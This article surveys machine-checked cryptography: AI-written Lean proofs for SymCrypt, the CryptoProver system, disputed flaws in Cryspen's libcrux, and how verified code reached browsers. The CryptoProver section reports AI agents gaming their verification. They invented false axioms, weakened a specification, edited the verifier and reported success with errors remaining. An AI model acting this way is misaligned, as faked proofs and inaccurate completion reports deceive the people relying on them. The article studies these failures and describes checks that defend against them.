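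In September, Ho and colleagues published a draft report on this work. They had proved functional correctness and the absence of panics for 16,680 lines of Rust, covering the versions for Intel-compatible and Arm processors. Much of this code, including all of the SHA-2, ML-DSA and FrodoKEM code, is experimental and not part of SymCrypt. FrodoKEM is a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. The table gives line counts, and its specification column includes only the transcription of each standard.

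| Component | Specification | Rust code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 and SHAKE | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| AES and AES-GCM | 205 | 3,194 | 21,815 |
| ML-DSA | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |
| FrodoKEM | 347 | 1,337 | 15,532 |
| Everything | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

AI agents wrote most of the proofs. Each agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs, and it keeps trying until the checker accepts its work. The agents first write a theorem for every Rust function and leave the proofs blank. People review the theorems about functions that other programs call, and then the agents fill in the proofs. The agents need human approval to change specifications, axioms or Rust code. Lean's small core program checks every finished proof, so readers don't have to trust the agent that wrote it.

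One of these proofs shows that ML-KEM always finishes. The program fills an array with random numbers below 3329, using output from SHAKE128, a SHA-3 function that can produce output of any length. It reads three bytes at a time, splits them into two 12-bit numbers and discards any that are 3329 or more. There is no obvious limit to how many it may discard. Barbosa and Schwabe had earlier found a way to prove that it still finishes. SHAKE128 repeatedly applies a permutation to its internal state, so the state must eventually return to its starting value. That value contains 43 groups of three zero bytes, and zero is an acceptable number, so a few cycles are enough to fill the array. A cycle may be astronomically long, so the theorem gives no useful limit on running time, but without it every theorem about ML-KEM would need the condition "if the program finishes". An agent wrote the 1,400-line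 proof in less than an hour.

### Bugs that proofs and tests both found

The most serious error in SymCrypt's own code was in SHAKE. A program can request SHAKE's output in several parts, and SymCrypt stores that output in 8-byte blocks. If one request ends partway through a block, the next should copy the rest of that block, then any whole blocks, then any remaining bytes. The Rust code followed this order but always wrote the whole blocks from the start of the caller's buffer, even when that overwrote the bytes it had just copied.

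Suppose a program requests 3 bytes and then 20. The second request should deliver 5 bytes from the first block, 8 from the second and 7 from the third. The faulty code writes the first 5 bytes correctly and then overwrites them with the 8 bytes of the second block. The next 5 positions keep whatever was in memory, and only the last 7 bytes are right.

The agent couldn't complete the proof for requests that start within a block. It drafted a bug report and proposed a one-line correction. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently through differential testing, which runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares the results. Testing could be expected to catch this error because it affects many ordinary sequences of requests, unlike a carry that goes wrong once in 2^64 cases. An external audit also found the other error that Ho and colleagues report in SymCrypt's ML-KEM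 code, a run-time check that required a number to be below 3329 when it could equal 3329.

The proofs made a clearer difference in a Rust implementation of FrodoKEM. A receiver in this scheme decrypts a message, encrypts the result again and compares the new ciphertext with the one it received. If the two differ, the receiver must return a value unrelated to the decrypted secret. The comparison combines all differences between two arrays into one 16-bit number d, which is 0 if the arrays are equal. It then computes d − 1 as a 32-bit number, shifts it right and keeps the lowest byte. If d is 0, the subtraction wraps around to a number whose bits are all 1, so equal arrays give 255, the code for "equal".

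The program shifted by 8 bits instead of 16. For d = 65,535, the usual value for two unrelated arrays of 16-bit numbers, d − 1 is 65,534, and shifting that by 8 bits leaves 255, the same result as for equal arrays. The program would then treat a tampered message as genuine and return a value that depends on the secret. Tests with genuine messages never reach this case. The theorem for the function is that the result is 255 if the arrays are equal and 0 otherwise, and Lean proved it automatically once the shift was correct.

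Ho and colleagues do not prove secret independence or anything else about timing, although SymCrypt's programmers write in constant-time style and test the compiled code for leaks. A reader also has to trust Aeneas, the program that supplies its input, the Rust compiler, and the team's models of 133 processor operations and similar functions. The team transcribed the manufacturer's descriptions of 122 of these into Rust and treated the other 11 as axioms.

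### CryptoProver and the invented axioms

Ho and colleagues mention that AI models still try to "cheat" by weakening a theorem or assuming something false. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, August 2026) documents such failures in detail. The paper's system, CryptoProver, writes proofs for existing Rust code using the verifier Verus. In Verus, programmers add contracts and proof steps to the source code, and the Z3 solver checks them.

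Their main example was curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for Curve25519 that Signal uses. Three people had already verified it in about five months. To test an early version of CryptoProver, Sun and colleagues replaced every proof in the verified copy with `admit()`, which makes Verus accept a statement without proof. This left 1,178 statements to prove. After 52 hours and $1,452 in AI model charges, the agent reported completing 97.1% of the verification conditions.

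A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented. Verus accepts axioms without proof, because every development needs some. Ten of the eleven were false. According to one, which had no precondition, every byte string is the encoding of every curve point in Ristretto, a way of encoding curve points as bytes. Two different byte strings would then both be the encoding of the same point and therefore equal, and from that contradiction Verus could prove anything. Another five proofs were valid in their own module but broke proofs in other modules, which the agent had not rechecked.

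In a fresh session, the model proved corrected versions of all eleven statements for $45, which showed that it could do the work properly. Sun and colleagues traced the inventions to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own growing notes. They also noticed that the agent followed the rule against changing the specification, which a program enforced, through all 451 rounds of work. It violated the rules against adding axioms and breaking other modules, which existed only in the written instructions.

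The later version enforces these rules with eight mechanical checks, which it runs after each round:

- The number of unproved statements must have gone down.
- No axiom may exist that was not there at the start.
- The contracts and definitions under proof must be identical, byte for byte, to those at the start.
- Every file the agent edited must still verify, as must the surrounding module.
- The agent may not change the verifier's settings or the checking programs.
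- It may not edit files that the experimenters have frozen.
- It may not read the old proof from the project's version history.
- It may not use any other Verus feature that accepts a statement without proof.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cover only the tricks that someone has thought of. But the checks proved necessary in other early trials, where they stopped one agent that had weakened a specification and another that had edited the verifier.

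For the main experiment, the researchers removed more of the old proof, including most of the intermediate statements, so the agent had to invent these as well as prove them. Using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver finished in 11.4 hours at a cost of $466.99. Verus accepted the entire library, with no changes to the executable code and no axioms beyond the 48 supplied. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, also succeeded but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55. When Claude Fable 5 worked on the same task without CryptoProver's checks and search tools, it stopped after 7.4 hours, at a cost of $1,117.17, and reported success with seven errors remaining.

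The agent's proof had less than half as many lines as the human one, and 108 of its 196 proof functions had no counterpart in the human proof. The agent is therefore unlikely to have simply reproduced that proof, although isolating the computer could not rule out that the model had seen parts of it in training.

Before the 11.4 hours began, people wrote the contracts for the functions that other programs call, the mathematical definitions behind them, and a trusted library of facts about arithmetic. They also chose the order in which the agent worked through the files. The trusted library included the facts about field arithmetic, the layer in which most of the errors described earlier occurred. A separate experiment did include this layer, but the agent received every statement and had to write only the proofs. It proved 1,430 of 1,433 statements for $748.02. The human version had left eight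 unproved, including the three that the agent failed to prove.

The second library was RustCrypto's chacha20, which nobody had verified before. The researchers wrote a specification from the standard and checked it, and Claude Opus 4.8 then produced the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proofs cover only the portable code, not the versions for vector instructions. For both libraries, the theorems cover functional correctness but not secret independence.

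### Which costs fell

Writing proofs now takes much less work. In 2017, the HACL* team needed about a person-week for a cipher, although that included writing the program and ensuring secret independence. Ho and colleagues first took about six months to verify the number-theoretic transform in ML-KEM, the part that speeds up the multiplication of polynomials. By September 2026, an agent could specify, program and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues caution that their tools changed so much over that period that they cannot measure the gain in productivity.

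They estimate that verifying Rust code from scratch costs a few dollars per line. At three dollars a line, the 16,680 lines would cost about $50,000. The price is still falling. On seven difficult proofs from this project, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost 60% less, and it was the only model tested that finished all seven without a restart.

The comparison between 11.4 hours and five months is of limited use because the five months are calendar time, nobody recorded how many hours the three people worked, and CryptoProver started with some material they had produced. Sun and colleagues expect a large saving in human effort but did not measure it.

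Proofs written by agents can also be harder to maintain. Human authors tend to divide an argument about arithmetic into small steps, so that a failure shows which step is wrong. The agents used Z3's search for nonlinear arithmetic 409 times where the human-written proof of curve25519-dalek had used it 92 times. If a change to the code makes such a search time out, the error message may not show why. Ho and colleagues already use agents to attempt these repairs, but nobody has yet maintained a large proof of this kind for years.

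People still have to check that the right theorem was proved. For SymCrypt, this means comparing 2,827 lines of specification and axioms with the standards and processor manuals, and reading the theorems about the functions that other programs call. Agents help draft the specifications, but an error in them would pass every later check. The researchers therefore run the specifications on official test vectors and prove general properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

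Protecting against timing leaks has hardly become easier. Cryspen's types still enforce secret independence only in the source code, and Bhargavan writes that the company proves nothing about side channels in the compiled program. Amazon's project goes furthest of the ML-KEM projects described here, because its proofs are about assembly that no compiler alters afterwards.

Getting code into a product takes much the same work as it did when Mozilla first adopted HACL*. For BoringSSL, Bhargavan and colleagues had to support about 100 combinations of compiler, processor and operating system. The C code translated from Rust took up about 40 kilobytes, more than the compiled Rust, and had to fit BoringSSL's existing format for keys. Google's engineers also had to be able to install the verification tools and rerun the proofs. Google gained speed from the new code, as the AVX2 version was about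 twice as fast as BoringSSL's own.

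## Faults in verified libraries and the limits of their proofs, 2017–2026

In February 2026 Bhargavan described the bugs found in HACL* over its nine years in use. Twice, the developers found an error in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the C stubs, about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code that come with the KaRaMeL compiler. Some of these bugs involved byte order, which differs between processors, and appeared on machines that the project's automated tests did not cover.

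The stubs make up just over 1% of the C and assembly code in HACL*, alongside 135,000 lines generated from 245,000 lines of verified source. Bhargavan does not say how many stub bugs there were, and as a co-author of HACL* he has an interest in its reputation. Bug reports are also much weaker evidence than the proofs about rare carry errors, because hardly any user would ever run into one.

Bhargavan was answering Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer whose firm, Symbolic Software, audits cryptographic code. Kobeissi had reported faults in two of Cryspen's libraries: libcrux, the source of Firefox's ML-KEM code, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), first published in February and last revised in June, describes thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

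### Bugs around the verified code

In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on two kinds of Arm computer. Some Arm processors have an instruction, useful for SHA-3, that XORs two numbers and rotates the result. For processors without it, libcrux used a substitute that Bhargavan had written by hand, which passed the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), this produced wrong SHA-3 hashes, which led to incorrect shared secrets in ML-KEM and invalid signatures in ML-DSA. Bhargavan's tests ran only on newer machines, which never used the substitute, and a single ordinary test on an older processor would have exposed the error.

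Another fault caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. Kobeissi calls it a cross-backend endianness bug. Backends are versions of the same code for different processors, and endianness is the order in which a program stores the bytes of a number. For example, 3329 is 13·256 + 1, so its two bytes are 13 and 1. A program that reads them in the opposite order gets 1·256 + 13 = 269. If two backends use different byte orders, each can still read its own data, so tests on one computer pass. The failure appears when one backend reads data written by the other.

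The most dangerous fault in hpke-rs concerned nonces, the numbers that must differ for every message encrypted under the same key. The library derived them from a 32-bit counter, which it checked against a limit too large for any 32-bit number to reach. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* explains that in a debug build, Rust stops the program when the counter overflows, but in a release build, the kind users run, the counter silently returned to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages.

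At a thousand messages per second, this would take about 50 days. An eavesdropper could then XOR two ciphertexts that share a nonce and obtain the XOR of the two messages, as in the small encryption scheme described earlier. With AES-GCM, the attacker could also recover the authentication key and forge messages. A proof that AES-GCM is implemented correctly cannot prevent this, because the caller is responsible for not reusing nonces.

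A different wrapper, in libcrux-psq, crashed when it received a forged ciphertext. The verified AES-GCM function correctly returned an error, but the wrapper called `.unwrap()`, which crashes a Rust program if there is an error, so a single malformed message was enough to crash it. The proper error handling was commented out on the next line. Another library, hpke-rs, lacked the check for an all-zero X25519 result that Firefox's hand-written wrapper contains.

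Some other reports were less serious. The Ed25519 code set five bits of a random seed to fixed values before hashing it, which reduced the number of possible keys from 2^256 to 2^251. Symbolic Software agrees that this is still far too many to search. It also objected that libcrux accepted two forms of each ECDSA signature. This matters to systems such as Bitcoin, where a changed signature can change a transaction's identifier, but it does not let an attacker forge a signature for a new message.

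### A wrong constant in the specification

Bhargavan wrote in his reply that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* answered with three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. (CE Labs is the post's name for Cryspen.)

One fault was in the F* definition of decompression. ML-KEM shortens its ciphertexts by replacing numbers from 0 to 3328 with numbers of only d bits. To decompress a d-bit number y, the receiver rounds 3329·y/2^d to the nearest integer. Integer division always rounds down, so a program has to add half the divisor first:

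(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

The specification instead added 1664 for every value of d. That number is correct for compression, which divides by 3329, and the author had apparently used it for both functions.

| d | y | libcrux specification | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for every number of bits, d, that ML-KEM uses. This is true when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, but when d is 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and zero is not one of them.

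The error is still an obvious one. ML-KEM uses the case d = 1 to encode the secret the server sends, turning each 0 bit into the number 0 and each 1 bit into 1665. Encryption then adds small random errors, and the receiver decrypts by reading any number up to 832 as a 0 bit. Under the faulty specification, a 0 bit becomes exactly 832, so the smallest positive error would turn it into a 1. Anyone who had run the specification on one official test vector, as Ho and colleagues do with theirs, would have noticed.

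The specification also defined encryption incorrectly. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed representation and has to convert the product back before adding ordinary polynomials to it. The definition left out this conversion for one of the two parts of the ciphertext. Bhargavan wrote both faulty definitions in August 2024, in the change that first added the specification.

The Rust program was right in both places, so neither error reached users. An attempt to finish the proofs would have failed and revealed the errors, because a correct program can't satisfy a wrong specification. Symbolic Software writes instead that finished proofs would have shown the program to be correct against the wrong definition. Nobody had finished the proofs, and the build settings made F* skip proof checking for the module that connects the encryption code to the specification, but Cryspen's status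 table listed that module as verified.

### An unchecked lemma

The third fault was in the proof for a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers from an array of bytes. These numbers range from 0 to 4095, but a lemma in the proof stated that each fits into a single bit. A developer had apparently copied the lemma from the function for 1-bit numbers without changing the bound. The developer added the lemma in March 2025, in a change meant to replace statements that F* had been accepting without proof.

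A false lemma that nobody checks can be used to prove anything, like the false axioms that an AI agent invented for curve25519-dalek. F* would have rejected this lemma but never checked it, because the module was on a list of slow modules, whose proofs F* accepts unchecked by default. Symbolic Software found no script or automatic test that turned on the full check. The status table listed the module's correctness as proved, while a comment at the top of the file gave its verification status as "Lax".

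In his reply, Bhargavan describes a stricter process, in which Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. The build settings that Symbolic Software quotes contradict this for the slow modules. Mozilla's procedure for HACL* in 2018 was stricter, because its test system reran the proofs for every submitted change.

Kobeissi's fourth example of this kind of fault concerns ML-DSA. The proofs for its AVX2 code were unsound because they relied on axioms based on an incorrect specification of multiplication. Developers often have to describe processor instructions by axioms, since a proof assistant cannot check the hardware itself. For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues reduced the risk of wrong axioms by transcribing most of the manufacturer's descriptions of the instructions into Rust programs, which can be run and tested.

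### What Cryspen conceded and fixed

Bhargavan conceded two bugs. One was the SHA-3 substitute ("mea culpa"), and the other was an error in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code, which Symbolic Software identifies as the Ed25519 fault. He also stressed that libcrux was a young, pre-release library and that not all of its code was verified yet. He did not mention hpke-rs or the nonce counter. Cryspen began to revise its documentation that week to describe more precisely what it had proved, and to clarify its policy on security advisories.

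On the same day, 12 February, Cryspen published an advisory listing fixes to several wrappers. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a copy in a public database, credits Kobeissi with first reporting the Ed25519 fault and the AES-GCM crash. Kobeissi and Cryspen had fallen out by then. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen closed its pull requests, blocked its account and accused it of bad faith, and Cryspen's chief executive merged the same fixes under his own name four days later. In his post, Bhargavan asks reviewers to report vulnerabilities by email and to be patient, but he doesn't discuss these events.

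The dispute over "no bugs in the verified code" is partly about what those words mean. None of Kobeissi's thirteen examples is a program that computed a wrong result despite an F*-checked proof of its correctness, so Bhargavan's sentence is true in this narrow sense. But Cryspen's documentation described modules as verified when F* had not checked their proofs, which would have misled a user who relied on it. Bhargavan's post appeared before the faults in the specifications became public, so it does not cover them. In the last revision of his paper, Kobeissi still counts four faults in the code that Cryspen presented as verified.

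Kobeissi also compares libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and finds the same types of failure in both, so he does not treat them as peculiar to Cryspen. The projects differ in whether they document the problem systematically, whether automatic tests run the proofs, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover. Amazon's description of its ML-KEM code is clear about coverage because it states separately what the proofs cover for the C code and for the assembly.

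### From Rust to F*

Hax translates Rust into F*, and a proof about the translation is useful only if the translation behaves like the Rust program. Kobeissi examined this step in *Verification Facade* (April 2026). Hax rewrites a program in 35 phases, none of which comes with a proof, and its F* library describes 113 basic operations by axioms. Kobeissi wrote five small programs to show what can go wrong, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that F* fully accepted three of them.

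The first of the three programs prepares a secret key for Ed25519. The standard requires the program to clear the highest bit of the key, but this one sets it. The next line uses `assume!`, which has no effect in Rust but makes F* accept without proof that the bit is clear. F* can prove that the bit is set, and from this contradiction it can prove any claim about the rest of the function. This happens only if a programmer writes the false assumption, which a reviewer can find by searching for `assume!`. Kobeissi suggests that hax should at least test whether an assumption contradicts what F* can already prove.

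His ML-KEM example depends on overflow. Hax treats an overflow as a crash, as Rust's debug builds do, but in a release build the number wraps around. If F* has proved that a function works for inputs within a certain range and a caller passes a larger number, the release build can return a wrong result without any warning. A verified caller has been proved to pass only inputs in that range, so the danger comes from unverified callers, much as it does for the C code from HACL*.

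The remaining accepted program is ChaCha20, which rotates 32-bit words by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. The F* library gave the type of the rotation function but did not define what it computes. F* would therefore also have accepted rotations by 15, 11, 7 and 6 bits, so the proof does little to show that the program computes ChaCha20. Ordinary test vectors would catch these wrong rotations, because they change almost every output.

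F* rejected the two other programs, which contain `while` loops. One is a simplified version of ML-DSA signing. The signer generates a candidate signature, discards it if it would reveal something about the secret key, and tries again. To show that such a loop ends, the programmer has to give hax a number that gets smaller with every repetition. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax uses 0, and F* must then prove that 0 is less than 0. Kobeissi concludes that F* can prove nothing about the loop and cannot distinguish a correct signer from one that keeps only the candidates it should discard.

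Cryspen describes this differently in its hax tutorial, telling users that the default "always fails" and showing how to replace it. By this account, a programmer who forgets the number gets an error from F* rather than a false proof. Kobeissi attributes the rejections in his tests to an unrelated limitation of F*. His criticism is strongest where developers respond to such errors by telling F* to skip the module, which he says they do in practice. Skipping can be hard to avoid, since a loop that ends only when a random candidate is good enough has no obvious number that decreases with each pass. The proof that ML-KEM's sampling loop ends, for example, needed an argument about the internal state of SHAKE128.

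Kobeissi also tested hax on arithmetic and on loops with a fixed number of repetitions, which it handles well. He found that F* checks this code for overflow and rejects a function whose result does not match its contract.

The hax developers have not answered the paper directly, but some of their work in 2026 addresses the same weaknesses. Cryspen's *Core-models* acknowledges that users have to trust hax's descriptions of Rust's standard library. The developers used to write these descriptions separately for each proof tool, including F*, but they now write most of them once, as simple Rust programs, and test them against the real library on many inputs. The tests must reach every line, with a few exceptions, and the developers also use AI systems to look for inconsistencies. The most basic operations on integers and sequences still need a hand-written description for each proof tool.

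Hax 0.4 also adds a new translation from Rust to Lean, based on Aeneas. Kobeissi had recommended this kind of translation to fix two further gaps, which concern Rust's references and the code that runs when a value is no longer needed. The new version may close them for Lean users. The translation to F*, on which libcrux's existing proofs depend, still uses the old 35-phase program.

### A proof about someone else's code

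BoringSSL, Chrome's cryptographic library, has a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and n, and the inverse of a modulo n if one exists. Programs need such inverses to generate RSA keys. A Coq proof developed with Fiat-Crypto covers the algorithm, but the C code is hand-written. Arquint (2026) points out in *GCD* that no formal link connects the proof to the C code. The proof would therefore still pass if a developer changed the code.

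Go 1.24's standard library included a version of the function that its author described as a direct port of BoringSSL's. Comments in the code cited the Coq proof as the reason to trust it. Three people reviewed the code, but the proof failed when Arquint tried to carry it over to Go.

The algorithm keeps two numbers, u and v, which start as a and n and get smaller until u is the greatest common divisor. It also keeps four coefficients such that

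u = A·a − B·n and v = D·n − C·a.

The proof depends on these equations holding after every step. For a = 1 and n = 3, the program starts with u = 1, v = 3, A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 and D = 1. Both u and v are odd, so it subtracts u from v, which leaves v = 2. It also adds A to C and B to D, so C and D are now both 1. The equation for v still holds, since 1·3 − 1·1 = 2.

To keep the coefficients small, BoringSSL sometimes subtracts n from C and a from D. It always does both or neither, so the changes cancel out. The Go code decided on each subtraction separately. In the example, C is less than n and stays at 1, but D has reached a, so the Go code reduces it to 0. The equation for v now gives 0·3 − 1·1 = −1, but v is 2.

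The Go function also accepted inputs with a ≥ n, which the Coq proof excludes and BoringSSL rejects when the program runs.

Arquint reported both differences in March 2026. Nobody knew then whether the Go function could return a wrong answer. A wrong answer could at worst have made key generation fail, because Go's RSA code checks the inverse before using it. Arquint later proved that the function had been correct all along, although the reason given in the code's comments was invalid. The separate reductions diverge only once u has reached its final value, and after that the program no longer uses C and D to change A.

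Go's developers accepted a corrected version, which is also 24% faster on average and is due to appear in Go 1.28. The new proof applies to the Go code itself. A verifier named Gobra checks it in 34 seconds, so Arquint's test system can repeat the check after every change. The proof needs 978 lines of annotations for 162 lines of code. It also assumes that 14 small functions, totaling 117 lines, meet their contracts, and it does not check for integer overflow.

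### Compilers and processors

A compiler can undo a protection against timing leaks while still compiling the code correctly. In the branch-free swap, it can infer from the surrounding code that the secret bit s is 0 or 1, so the mask made from s is all zeros or all ones. The calculation therefore has the same result as "if s is 1, swap x and y", and the compiler can replace it with that branch.

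C and Rust require the compiler to preserve a program's results but not its running time, so the compiler may choose whichever instructions it expects to be fastest. It may keep the XORs, or use an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. If it expects to save time by skipping the work when s is 0, it may insert a branch, which reveals the bit.

Division raises a similar problem. A compiler can translate a division by 3329 into either the processor's division instruction or a multiplication and a shift, and a reader can't tell which from the source code. The secret types in HACL* and libcrux rule out division, but they cannot stop a compiler from inserting a branch.

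Bhargavan calls this a systematic problem, which Cryspen, like the developers of other libraries, tries to reduce through careful coding. He advises anyone particularly worried about such attacks to contact the company before using libcrux. Compilers can also have bugs that produce incorrect code, as when GCC miscompiled the first P-256 code from Fiat-Crypto.

Two projects published in November 2026 do not rely on the compiler being correct. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's protocol library from its compiled machine code for Arm processors. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the theorems and describe the processor. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental library that language models wrote in assembly for six processor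 families, so it needs no compiler. Its developers report that every algorithm has proofs of correctness and secret independence.

Both projects still need an accurate description of the processor. A proof of secret independence usually assumes that multiplication takes the same time for all numbers, but on the ARM Cortex-M3 it does not. The same machine code, with the same proof, can therefore be safe on one processor and leak a key on another.

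## How long the path took and what set its length

Verified cryptography took from five months to four decades to reach a browser, depending on the starting point. The table gives the time to Firefox 57 (November 2017) and Chrome 64 (January 2018). Some rows subtract only the years, so they can be off by almost a year. The others count months. For example, June 2005 to November 2017 is 12·(2017 − 2005) + (11 − 6) = 149 months.

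| Starting point | To Firefox 57 | To Chrome 64 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, 1976 | 2017 − 1976 = 41 years | 2018 − 1976 = 42 years | How old was the field? |
| Provable security, 1982 | 2017 − 1982 = 35 years | 2018 − 1982 = 36 years | How old were security reductions? |
| Halevi's call for tools, June 2005 | 144 + 5 = 149 months | 156 − 5 = 151 months | How long after cryptographers asked for proof checkers? |
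| CryptoVerif, 2006 | 2017 − 2006 = 11 years | 2018 − 2006 = 12 years | How long after a tool first found such proofs? |
| Verified X25519 assembly, 2014 | 2017 − 2014 = 3 years | 2018 − 2014 = 4 years | How long after the first proof about fast code for this curve? |
| Start of Fiat-Crypto, September 2015 | – | 36 − 8 = 28 months | How long did a new project need? |
| HACL* preprint, June 2017 | 11 − 6 = 5 months | – | How quickly did a browser maker ship a finished result? |

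The dashes mean that Firefox 57 contained no Fiat-Crypto code and Chrome 64 contained no HACL* code. The first two dates come from Barthe. The start date for Fiat-Crypto is 10 September 2015, when its public repository appeared, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

The 41 years are a poor measure of how hard verification is, because Daniel Bernstein published Curve25519 only in 2006 and the standard that the HACL* team transcribed into F* dates from 2016. The five months understate the difficulty, because researchers publish a preprint when most of the work is done. Two of HACL*'s developers had already published their slower F* library in 2016.

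Chrome's last step was also short. The abstract of the 2017 PLDI talk *Correct-by-Construction Generation of Fast Code for Elliptic Curves* still called Fiat-Crypto "a work-in-progress Coq library". On 8 November 2017, Erbsen wrote the change that brought generated P-256 code into BoringSSL, and the maintainers merged it 33 days later. The 28 months are probably the most useful figure for someone planning a similar project, although they exclude any thinking that came before the repository.

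### Two lines of proof

For the proofs behind Firefox 57, the HACL* team started from the text of an internet standard, and for those behind Chrome 64, the Fiat-Crypto team started from the definition of arithmetic modulo a prime. Neither team needed a theorem from CryptoVerif or EasyCrypt. The longer intervals suggest that cryptographers proved schemes secure on paper, then checked those proofs by machine, and finally extended them to running code, but these two projects did not follow that path.

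Barbosa and colleagues describe what it would take to connect a security proof to fast code. Someone has to establish four things:

1. The design is secure in the cryptographers' model.
2. A simple reference program implements the design correctly.
3. The optimised program computes the same results as the reference program.
4. The optimised program does not leak secrets through side channels.

For X25519, HACL* covers the second and third points with one proof against the specification, and the fourth as far as the C compiler. Fiat-Crypto covers the third for field arithmetic. Neither covers the first. In their comparison of verified implementations, Barbosa and colleagues mark security proofs as "not applicable" to elliptic-curve arithmetic, which is a component of secure schemes rather than a complete scheme.

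That comparison has 22 entries, all with at least two kinds of guarantee. Only one, an implementation of the hash function SHA-3, combines a security proof, correctness and leakage proofs for the assembly, and competitive speed. Its developers used EasyCrypt to prove that SHA-3's overall construction behaves like a random function if its inner building block is ideal. They then used EasyCrypt and Jasmin to prove that their vectorised assembly computes this construction without leaking secrets. The 2015 HMAC proof also connected security to code, but the code was slower.

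The proof for Project Everest's TLS record layer was machine-checked except for one step. According to Parno's *Developing Fast, Mechanically-Verified Cryptographic Code*, the theorem assumes a cipher that is a PRF, a field for computing authentication tags and an unambiguous way of encoding messages. Under those assumptions, the F* code is correct and an attacker's advantage has a concrete bound. The argument about probabilities in the field remained on paper. Firefox and Chrome did not adopt this record layer.

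The MIT group worked on code first and began to study extensions, including security proofs of protocols, after Fiat-Crypto was already in Chrome and Firefox, according to MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Cryptography*.

The two lines did share people and tools. Everest needed verified primitives for its version of TLS, which was one reason to write HACL*. Barthe, who worked on EasyCrypt, helped organise the workshops where Mozilla's engineers met the HACL* developers. Security proofs may therefore have helped verified code reach browsers sooner, but the 12 years since Halevi's proposal do not measure how long it takes to turn a security proof into a product.

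### Waiting for tools

HACL* depends on tools that did not exist in 2005. Its solver, Z3, appeared in 2008, F* followed a few years later, and the translator from F* to C was still new in 2017. Coq is much older, but the MIT group needed many months to make it generate code.

Parno's figures for the Vale assembly language show how much of the work went into tools. The language took 12 person-months and its leakage checker 6, while four verified programs took 12.25 in total:

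| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Vale language | 12 |
| Leakage checker | 6 |
| First SHA program | 6 |
| AES-CBC | 5 |
| SHA, ported from OpenSSL | 0.75 |
| Poly1305 | 0.5 |

Work on tools took 18 of the 30.25 person-months, or 60%. The second SHA program took an eighth as long as the first, partly because the team could reuse specifications and lemmas. A group that wanted to verify a single function in 2014 would have had to do most of the work of verifying many.

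Speed was the other obstacle. Parno divides earlier implementations into "verified but slow" and "fast but non-verified". Swamy (2019), another member of Everest, charts the speed of verified ciphers and hash functions from 2013 onwards, which rises from near the bottom of the scale to several gigabytes per second. The chart exaggerates the progress because it starts with SHA-256 and ends with AES-GCM, for which processors have special instructions. A better comparison is between the F* curve library of 2016 and HACL* a year later. They shared authors and a proof language, but only HACL* was fast, and only HACL* reached Firefox. HACL* also came as readable C, so speed may not be the only reason it got there.

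Speed was not an absolute condition, however, since BoringSSL accepted slower P-256 key exchanges on 32-bit phones to close a timing leak.

Bernstein (2017) wrote the day after Mozilla's announcement that the simplicity of Curve25519 was "a big part" of what had made the verified code possible. He designed the curve, so he has an interest in the claim, but the order of events in Firefox supports it. Mozilla shipped X25519 in 2017 and scheduled verified P-256 code for 2020. In Chrome, generated P-256 arithmetic came just one version after Curve25519. The curve's simplicity seems to have mattered more to people who wrote each program and its proof by hand than to people who generated the code.

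A short specification helped with both curves. Erbsen (2017), in *Crafting certified elliptic curve cryptography implementations in Coq*, notes that the full definition of an elliptic-curve cryptosystem fits on the back of a napkin, while fast implementations run to thousands of lines. Everest's members, by contrast, worked on primitives and TLS at the same time, though Mozilla took only the primitives. Parno counts 40,000 lines of protocol code in OpenSSL, and TLS also has to handle certificates and old versions.

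### Waiting for adopters

Demand for proofs was visible by January 2015, when the OpenSSL team presented its arithmetic bugs to researchers as an open challenge. Nobody could yet offer library maintainers verified curve code that was fast, portable and easy to review, so for the next two years maintainers were mainly waiting for tools.

Publicly reported bugs made maintainers receptive to verified code. Mozilla justified its use of HACL* by pointing to dozens of vulnerability reports in popular cryptographic libraries within a year. Most of the faults Mozilla described were memory errors, and only a few involved wrong results. But programmers had been finding serious arithmetic bugs since at least 2007, so bugs alone cannot explain why verified code arrived in 2017.

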